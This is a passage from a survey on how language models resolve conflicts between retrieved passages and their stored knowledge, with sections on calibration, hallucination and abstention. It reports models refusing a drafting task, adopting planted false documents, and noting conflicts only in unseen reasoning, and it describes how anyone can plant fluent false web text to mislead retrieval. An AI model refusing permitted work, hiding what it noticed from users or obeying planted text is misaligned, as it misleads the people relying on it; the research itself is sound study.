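Du and colleagues took 122 relation types from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each one, they tested 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4, using 600 contexts built from templates. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, context influenced answers significantly less for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 relation types on open questions and in 61 on yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

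The comparison between real and invented names is the most direct evidence that models rely more on passages when a subject is unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence about subjects that are real but rare, because invented names are an extreme case. Du and colleagues also counted how often a subject and its answer appear within 50 words of each other in the training text. The rank correlation between that count and susceptibility, their score for how much context changes the model's answer probabilities, was only −0.23. The score also rises when the model had no stored fact for the context to contradict. To measure how often a model gives up an answer it already has, researchers need to give it passages that contradict that answer.

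### Stubborn and receptive models

Early experiments on such conflicts seemed to contradict each other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5 models to answer Natural Questions with one retrieved passage, then tested them on edited passages. In a sentence about the First World War, for example, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured this tendency with the memorization ratio,

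*M* = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers),

using only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage.

The ratio was 27.1% on test questions that shared an answer with a training question, but only 1.5% on the others. Much of the "memory" in this experiment therefore came from the question-answering training rather than from general text. On questions with shared answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio was also higher when the training passages had often lacked the answer, presumably because those models had learned to rely less on passages. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%.

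Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They recorded each model's own answer to a question, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage says Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the government's official website. When two passages supported the different answer and none supported the model's own, the models chose their own answer in only 1.7% to 15.8% of PopQA conflicts.

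The same models often answered from memory when the researchers only swapped a name in existing text, as in "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the monument is still a clue to the original answer. Both tests used the same models, so comparing the tests gives better evidence about the effect of the text than comparing the two papers.

Xie and colleagues also gave the models one passage supporting each answer. GPT-4 then chose its original answer 65.4% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. They call this strong confirmation bias, but a reader with no preference would choose each answer half the time, so ChatGPT's 43.0% shows no bias towards memory. The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama-2-7B chose its original answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. Yang,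 Liu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, where seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence.

### Three situations

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that the studies disagree because they mix three situations. If the prompt contains only a conflicting passage, the quality of the passage decides the outcome. If the prompt also contains the model's own answer, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, they outweigh everything else.

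To test this account, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions, divided into three groups by page views, and paired each question with a conflicting statement such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one version, the models saw only the statement and the question. In another, they first answered from memory and then saw the statement as a new, disagreeing source. In a separate test on 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the conflicting answer. "Rare" and "popular" are the groups with the fewest and most page views.

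| Model | Statement alone, rare | Statement alone, popular | After own answer, rare | After own answer, popular | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

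Popularity made little difference when the statement stood alone, except for Llama. Once the model had given its own answer, popularity mattered a lot for every model but Gemini. The instruction had the biggest effect on the three commercial models, which evidently could resist the statement but didn't by default. Because the study paired its questions with deliberately conflicting statements, it doesn't show how often the same instruction would make a model reject a genuine correction.

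The account is less convincing for the 2021 results, which it attributes to incoherent passages. People who checked a sample of Longpre and colleagues' ordinary substitutions judged 84% fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. Incoherence also cannot explain why the ratio was 27.1% for answers that appeared in training and 1.5% for the rest, since the researchers edited both sets of passages in the same way. How the models were trained must explain part of the difference between the two studies.

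Another claim in this account is that giving a model many passages almost eliminates its reliance on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2% to 15% of that reliance remained even after the researchers altered every passage.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller varied the coherence of the text, which Jeripity Venkata did not do. In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), they tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". When they replaced the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

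Factors other than coherence can also produce this effect. With Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, similar filler sometimes lowered the rate by more than 25 points. Changing the wording of the question could shift the share of answers that matched a model's memory by up to 95 points. A percentage for how often a model follows its context therefore means little without the exact prompt.

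Larger models generally relied more on memory. Models also relied more on memory for countries that appear often in text, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may have learned even the less common countries well. Few countries are as obscure as the least popular subjects in PopQA, so the result doesn't show that how often a model has seen a subject no longer matters for rare films.

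A model's preference for context or memory may have a fairly simple form inside the network. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that they could shift models towards either source by changing their internal activity along a single direction. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks with retrieved documents. Developers could use it to adjust how much a model relies on each source, but they would still have to choose the setting for each question.

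### Facts that change

Retrieval should be most useful for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but *DYNAMICQA* (2024) suggests that passages have less influence on these facts. The dataset contains static facts, facts that change over time, and disputed facts, and measures how changeable each one is by counting its edits on Wikidata and Wikipedia. The more edits a fact had, the less a passage with a new answer changed the model's output. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), Augenstein, one of the dataset's creators, reports that changeability predicted how much a passage influenced the model's output better and more consistently than a fact's popularity did.

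The effect is modest, because the paper's statistical model explains only 14% of the variation in persuasion. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which is based on Du and colleagues' persuasion score. A passage that raises the probability of the new answer to 100% scores ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 if the model started at 30%, but 4.6 if it started at 1%. A model that has read several past answers to a question may already give the new answer some probability, and so score lower even when it follows the passage.

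The finding did not hold on PopQA. When Jeripity Venkata compared the two predictors on the 450 questions, popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits did not. However, PopQA is mostly about stable facts, such as the directors of films, and the study counted edits to a subject's whole Wikidata entry instead of edits to the specific fact. Changeability probably matters only in datasets where the answers change.

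*DYNAMICQA* also reports that a model's uncertainty does not consistently predict whether a passage will change its answer. This is a problem for gates that retrieve when the model is uncertain, because they rely on the passage to change the answer in those cases.

### False passages

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models follow the right source when a document and their memory disagree. It gave six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, along with documents containing either the correct answer or an altered one. When only the document was right, the models followed it 79% to 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

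The models were less likely to adopt large errors from a document than small ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, although the reference gives 30 mg. It adopted a false figure of 45 mg from an altered document, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow a document if they had given their own answer a high probability.

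Those models are now old, but newer ones still often follow false documents. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers wrote realistic documents supporting wrong answers to questions in health, economics and psychology, and kept only questions that every model answered correctly from memory at least 80% of the time. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the document's answer. They resisted more often on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are easier to spot. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often.

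The researchers also found that only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict to the user. Most failures showed no sign that the model had detected a contradiction. In other cases, the model pointed out the conflict but still gave the false answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning, which the user may never see, than in the explanation they gave the user.

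The models were least likely to warn about plausible errors. In a second test, they were given realistic tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting a leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. These documents were false by design, so the results don't measure how often users encounter such errors. According to Augenstein, conflicts are rare in text retrieved from real sources, and synthetic tests exaggerate their importance.

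### Decoding that favours the passage

If developers know that the passage should win, they can change how the model chooses its words. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, with and without the passage, and combines the resulting logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

*z* = (1 + α) · *z*(with passage) − α · *z*(without passage).

The subtraction penalizes words that the model would have favoured anyway. Suppose that without the passage a model gives its remembered answer a probability of 90% and the passage's answer 10%, and that with the passage the split is 60 to 40. With α = 1, the odds in favour of the passage's answer become

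(0.4/0.6)² / (0.1/0.9) = 4,

so its probability rises from 40% to 80%. The formula does exactly the same if the passage is wrong. As Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, point out, greater reliance on the context is then the wrong behaviour.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, vary α from token to token, because most words in an answer involve no conflict. At each token *t*, their method calculates

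α = max(0.1, 1.5 · (0.5*O* + 0.3*S* + 0.2*N*)).

Here *O* measures how much the passage changes the probabilities of the next token, and *S* measures how much it changes the model's hidden states. *N* measures how far the prediction shifts between the middle and final layers when the passage is in the prompt. A name that contradicts the model's memory gets a strong correction, while a word such as "the" gets a very weak one.

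Yu and colleagues tested FIDES on PopQA questions to which models had strong remembered answers, using passages altered to support different ones. Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 72.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 84.1% with a fixed α, 86.7% with AdaCAD, which chooses one α for each response, and 90.6% with FIDES. The altered answers were false, so a higher percentage means more false answers. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not check whether the evidence is true. It detects the conflict but always resolves it in favour of the passage. It is therefore suitable for the price list but risky for text from an open web search.

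### Comparing confidence

A system can instead answer the question both with and without the passage and keep the answer the model gives with more confidence. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by average token probability. Answers based on a passage tend to get high probabilities whether or not the passage is right, so a better version ranks each answer against others produced the same way and compares the percentiles. On the ClashEval cases where exactly one source was right, the percentile version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

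The method reduces one kind of error and increases another. The published rates imply that half of these cases had a false passage. On those, GPT-4o's rate of following the passage fell from 61% to 21%. On the cases with a correct passage, its rate of wrongly keeping to memory rose from 4% to 17%. If a fraction *w* of conflicts involve a false passage, the share in which the model picks the wrong source changes from

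0.61*w* + 0.04(1 − *w*) to 0.21*w* + 0.17(1 − *w*).

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.25, so by this estimate, comparing confidence helps GPT-4o only if the passage is the wrong source in more than a quarter of such conflicts. With a carefully edited collection, following the passage every time would probably produce fewer errors.

### Checking for a conflict

Chen and colleagues have the model examine the conflict in words, so their method works with commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. A single prompt asks it to

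1. give the answer that the retrieved text supports,
2. give the answer from its own knowledge,
3. compare the two,
4. identify the claim that causes any conflict and judge whether it contradicts established facts, and
5. settle on a final answer.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered passages. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their conditions.

| Type of alteration | No passage | Ordinary retrieval | Simple warning | Five steps |
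|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 43.7 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Logical contradiction | 40.7 | 56.0 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Changed time | 50.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Average | 44.7 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 78.1 |

The simple warning is an instruction to use the context but override it when it conflicts with established facts. It accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary retrieval. The five steps add a clear gain only for swapped names and logical contradictions. On three Claude models, the five steps raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points over ordinary retrieval.

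In the first column, the model seems to have done more than choose between its memory and a false passage. With swapped names, it answered 43.7% of questions correctly without a passage, but 88.0% with an altered passage and the five steps. Either the altered text still contained useful clues, or the steps helped the model recall more, as thinking does. The model also carries out the second step with the passage already in the prompt, so its answer at that step may not come purely from memory.

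The written comparison also doesn't always determine the final answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into it or cut it short, Gemini's accuracy dropped sharply, but the Claude models' accuracy changed much less. The explanation a user reads may therefore have had little influence on the answer.

### Which answer is warranted

Some simple probability helps to show when a model should follow the passage. Let *s* be the chance that a passage of this kind gives the right answer, and *m* the chance that the model's memory does, both judged before anyone compares the two answers. If the sources make their errors independently, then when they disagree,

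- the passage is right with a probability proportional to *s*(1 − *m*),
- the memory is right with a probability proportional to *m*(1 − *s*), and
- neither is right with a probability proportional to (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

This assumes that the question has one right answer and that two wrong answers almost never match. The passage is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *m*. The table below applies the rule to four cases with invented figures.

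| Question and source | *s* | *m* | Passage right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of an obscure film, encyclopedia article | 90% | 10% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Director of a famous film, encyclopedia article | 90% | 95% | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| Director of a famous film, anonymous web page | 60% | 95% | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| Head of a well-known company, recent news report | 90% | 69% | 74% | 18% | 8% |

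In the last row, the model had a 95% chance of knowing who ran the company when its training ended two years ago. If the post has a 15% chance of changing hands each year, the chance that the model's answer is still right is 0.95 × 0.85² ≈ 69%. A fact's age can therefore reverse the choice between memory and passage even when the model's memory is strong, and the model's confidence does not reflect this.

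The value of *s* also has to account for the chance that the passage is about the wrong subject, like the biography of Noel Black that misled davinci-003.

Models' behaviour only partly fits this rule. They tend to resist passages about familiar subjects, where *m* is usually high, and they often reject wildly implausible values. But *DYNAMICQA* suggests that they may also resist updates to changeable facts, where *m* falls fastest. Fluent wording, passage order and the phrasing of the question also strongly affect their answers, though none of these is good evidence that an answer is true.

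This matters most when somebody has planted the text. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit a shared document can write a fluent false answer to a question others are likely to ask. When Chen and colleagues put common misconceptions into the context as a worst case, a model with ordinary retrieval answered only 15.0% of questions correctly. Xie and colleagues found that models usually side with the majority, so extra passages offer little protection if one person can write several of them. For text that outsiders can write, *s* should depend much more on who could have written it and whether independent sources agree than on how convincing it sounds.

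The second row of the table is the hardest for a system to handle. The encyclopedia and the model are both usually right, but here at least one of them is wrong, and the better choice still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If the model gives only one answer, the user can't see that risk. The model could instead report both answers and where each came from, or search again for a source that doesn't rely on the encyclopedia.

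## When an unaided answer can be trusted

Both the rule for settling conflicts and any decision to rely on an answer without searching require an estimate of *m*, the chance that the model's memory is right. The wording of an answer reveals little about *m*, because a model states a guess as fluently as a stored fact. Users and developers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as the model's record on similar questions, whether it was allowed to decline to answer, and how confident it was.

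### Accuracy, precision and calibration

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 60%. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 60/80 = 75%. Precision is the better guide for someone deciding whether to believe an answer the model has given.

Calibration measures how well the model's confidence matches its results. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers, about 90% of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and precision in each band:

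ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |precisionᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 50 of the 80 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 40 of them are right, while the other 30 average 60% and 20 are right. The error is (50/80) · 0.15 + (30/80) · 0.07 ≈ 0.12. A low error doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A model that gave all 80 answers a confidence of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

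Overall precision can also mislead when the question is about a rare fact. If 50 of the 80 answers were about famous subjects and 48 of those were right, but only 12 of the 30 about obscure subjects were, precision would be 96% for the first group and 40% for the second. Developers can check for this by grading a sample of answers from each group separately. Sixty answers without an error are fairly good evidence that a group's error rate is below 5%, since a model with a 5% error rate would answer 60 questions without a mistake less than 5% of the time.

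### A floor from facts seen once

Some errors are predictable from the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a minimum error rate for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. Their main example is birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

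The minimum depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the data contains ten statements of birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a politician's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person known only from an obituary. The singleton rate is 2/10 = 20%.

We can estimate the chance that the next draw will be something new by the share of the sample made up of things seen only once, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions drawn in the same way will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model can only guess among 365 dates for these people, so it will nearly always be wrong.

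These errors concern facts the model never saw. The number of facts it saw exactly once only helps estimate how many such questions to expect, and the minimum error rate holds even for a model that memorizes all of those single-exposure facts. Real models probably do worse, because one exposure is rarely enough to store a fact.

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

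where *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the minimum is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With a million examples, it falls below 8%, so the argument has most force for large bodies of text.

The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, that the training data contains no errors, and that users ask about each subject in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Errors in the data would tend to make models less accurate, so assuming none favors the model. Randomness is a fair assumption for birthdays but not for PopQA's questions about countries, which a model can often answer from a place name. PopQA also includes more obscure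 subjects than ordinary text does, so a model's error rate on it could be well above the singleton rate.

### How abstention escapes the floor

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this with the term δ. This is roughly the difference between the probability the model assigns to its favoured responses and their probability in the training data. Pretraining keeps δ small because it trains the model to match the text.

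Suppose every birthday question in the training data comes with a date. A model recalls all the birthdays it has seen and answers "I don't know" to the remaining 20% of questions. It makes no errors, but its answer to those questions never appears in the data. This makes δ about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and reduces the minimum to zero. To abstain, a model must therefore depart from the pattern of its training text, and later training can train it to do so.

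Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from abstaining. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model always scores at least as well by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". PopQA's accuracy score also favors guessing over abstaining.

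They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points at a threshold of 50%, where the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 at a threshold of 75%, where the penalty is 3. (The paper gives the second penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) This scoring makes honest abstention worthwhile, but a model can respond to it properly only if its confidence is a good guide to *p*.

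### Frontier models without search

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests factual recall and penalizes wrong answers. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answers wrongly, answers only in part or declines.

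Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy, *a*, satisfies *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 59%. The table shows what these scores imply, to within about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Precision |
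|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable gives more correct answers, but an answer from Gemini is much more likely to be right. Fable is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. At a penalty of 3, Gemini would score 45 and Fable 2, assuming that neither changed its behaviour when told about the penalty.

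Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, shows the same split. It ranked first on the benchmark for accuracy and 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 news report. The balance can also shift between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Developers therefore need to measure precision again when they switch versions.

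Closed-book scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis reported a top net score of 33 and a top accuracy of 57%. The rise from 33 to 54 understates the improvement, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

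Models also get a substantial share of questions wrong on other tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. On a separate set of 100 hard questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27%, so 69% of the answers it gave were correct.

These figures don't apply to the same models with search. Search usually raises accuracy, but in tests by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues it also made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Developers therefore have to measure precision with search separately.

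### Choosing what to say

These benchmark scores don't show whether answers about obscure subjects are less precise. In *Beyond Questions*, where models listed facts about each subject, GPT-5.4 left out more about obscure subjects, but its precision hardly changed with popularity. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 63% for the most popular of three groups of subjects and 51% for each of the other two. Llama 4 Scout's precision stayed between 51% and 54%, so steady precision alone doesn't make a model reliable.

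GPT-5.4's precision probably stayed steady partly because of the instructions, which told the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject and to expect as few as five or ten facts about an obscure one. A model could therefore leave out anything doubtful. It has much less room to do that when a user asks who directed a particular film, because it must either name somebody or decline. GPT-5.4's precision on obscure subjects therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would answer such a question correctly.

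The precision figures are also probably somewhat too low. A statement counted as correct only if another model found support for it in ten retrieved passages, and only 91.5% of facts taken from the subjects' own Wikipedia articles passed this check. In the study's main test, which did not divide subjects by popularity, the passages contradicted just 6.7% of GPT-5.4's statements.

A harder test of whether models avoid making up facts used 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", so the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Even GPT-5.4 can therefore produce details about a subject it has no information on.

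### Confident errors

Models seem to do worse when they have to name an answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their assistant versions, on 12,509 PopQA questions and 9,758 TriviaQA questions. They told the assistants to reply with only a name. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and called an error confident if its confidence was at least 0.95. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.97.

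The assistants made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. Those multiples exaggerate the loss of reliability, because the assistants also gave many more confident correct answers. The next table shows one model, Llama-3.1-8B, at successive stages of training. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers, as a share of questions | Precision of confident answers |
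|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 7% | 96% |
| After training on example answers | 258 | 14% | 92% |
| After training on preferred answers | 621 | 24% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 28% | 87% |

A confident answer from the final model is still usually right, but the chance that it is wrong has risen from about 4% to 13%. Across the five pairs of models, the paper's main results imply that the share of confident answers that were correct fell from 96–97% to 74–90%. The different counts in its appendix imply a fall from about 99% to 85–94%. Both sets of figures show a fall, but its size is uncertain.

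Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training on preferred answers. This training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without limit, even when the model has no information that favours either. When they capped the gap in Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35%, but only after unusually long training.

On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. Asking again often didn't expose these errors, as 68% of those the assistants made kept recurring across ten sampled answers. Disagreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the base models (AUC 0.78), but hardly better than chance in the assistants (0.51). This is a serious problem for retrieval gates that rely on it.

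Prompting the model to be cautious did not solve the problem either. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, it made 5.6% fewer confident errors but kept only 65% of its correct answers.

These results come from small models and don't establish that further training always makes confidence less reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon has also had such training and declines many of the questions it can't answer. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. For the small assistants in this study, a high token probability is a weak reason to skip a search on a moderately obscure subject.

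### People and groups with little coverage

Mallen and colleagues warned in 2022 that models were likely to be less reliable about minority groups. The seen-once argument gives a reason to expect this. Suppose 5% of the birthday statements about people from one region concern someone mentioned only once, compared with 50% for another region. If there is enough text about each region, a base model that is well calibrated for both will get at least about 5% of birthday questions wrong for the first and 50% for the second. Search may not close the gap, because less text also means less for a search system to find.

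*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later evidence. In the most direct test, models ranked United States holidays accurately but did substantially worse on events in regions with less online coverage, including Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The paper also cites a study in which open models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the patients' relevant signs. The models still had to link those signs to a disease themselves.

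In other evidence from the review, models do much worse in Amharic and Sepedi than in English. They also often fail reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardized English. Missing facts can't explain this gap between dialects, because the tasks are the same. Some people may therefore be at a disadvantage both because models have stored less about their communities and because models make poorer use of what they have stored when the question is in those people's own language or dialect.

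The results for people in *Beyond Questions* show why counting only the facts a model recovers is a poor measure of this problem. People were the weakest of ten subject areas for all three models tested. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 produced nearly the same share of the known facts about 100 people, at 13.5% and 12.6%. But the reference texts supported 82% of GPT-5.4's statements and only 35% of DeepSeek's, and they contradicted another 15% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.4 often said nothing about little-known people, returning an empty list for 32 of the 100. The researchers suspect this is a result of safety training rather than missing knowledge.
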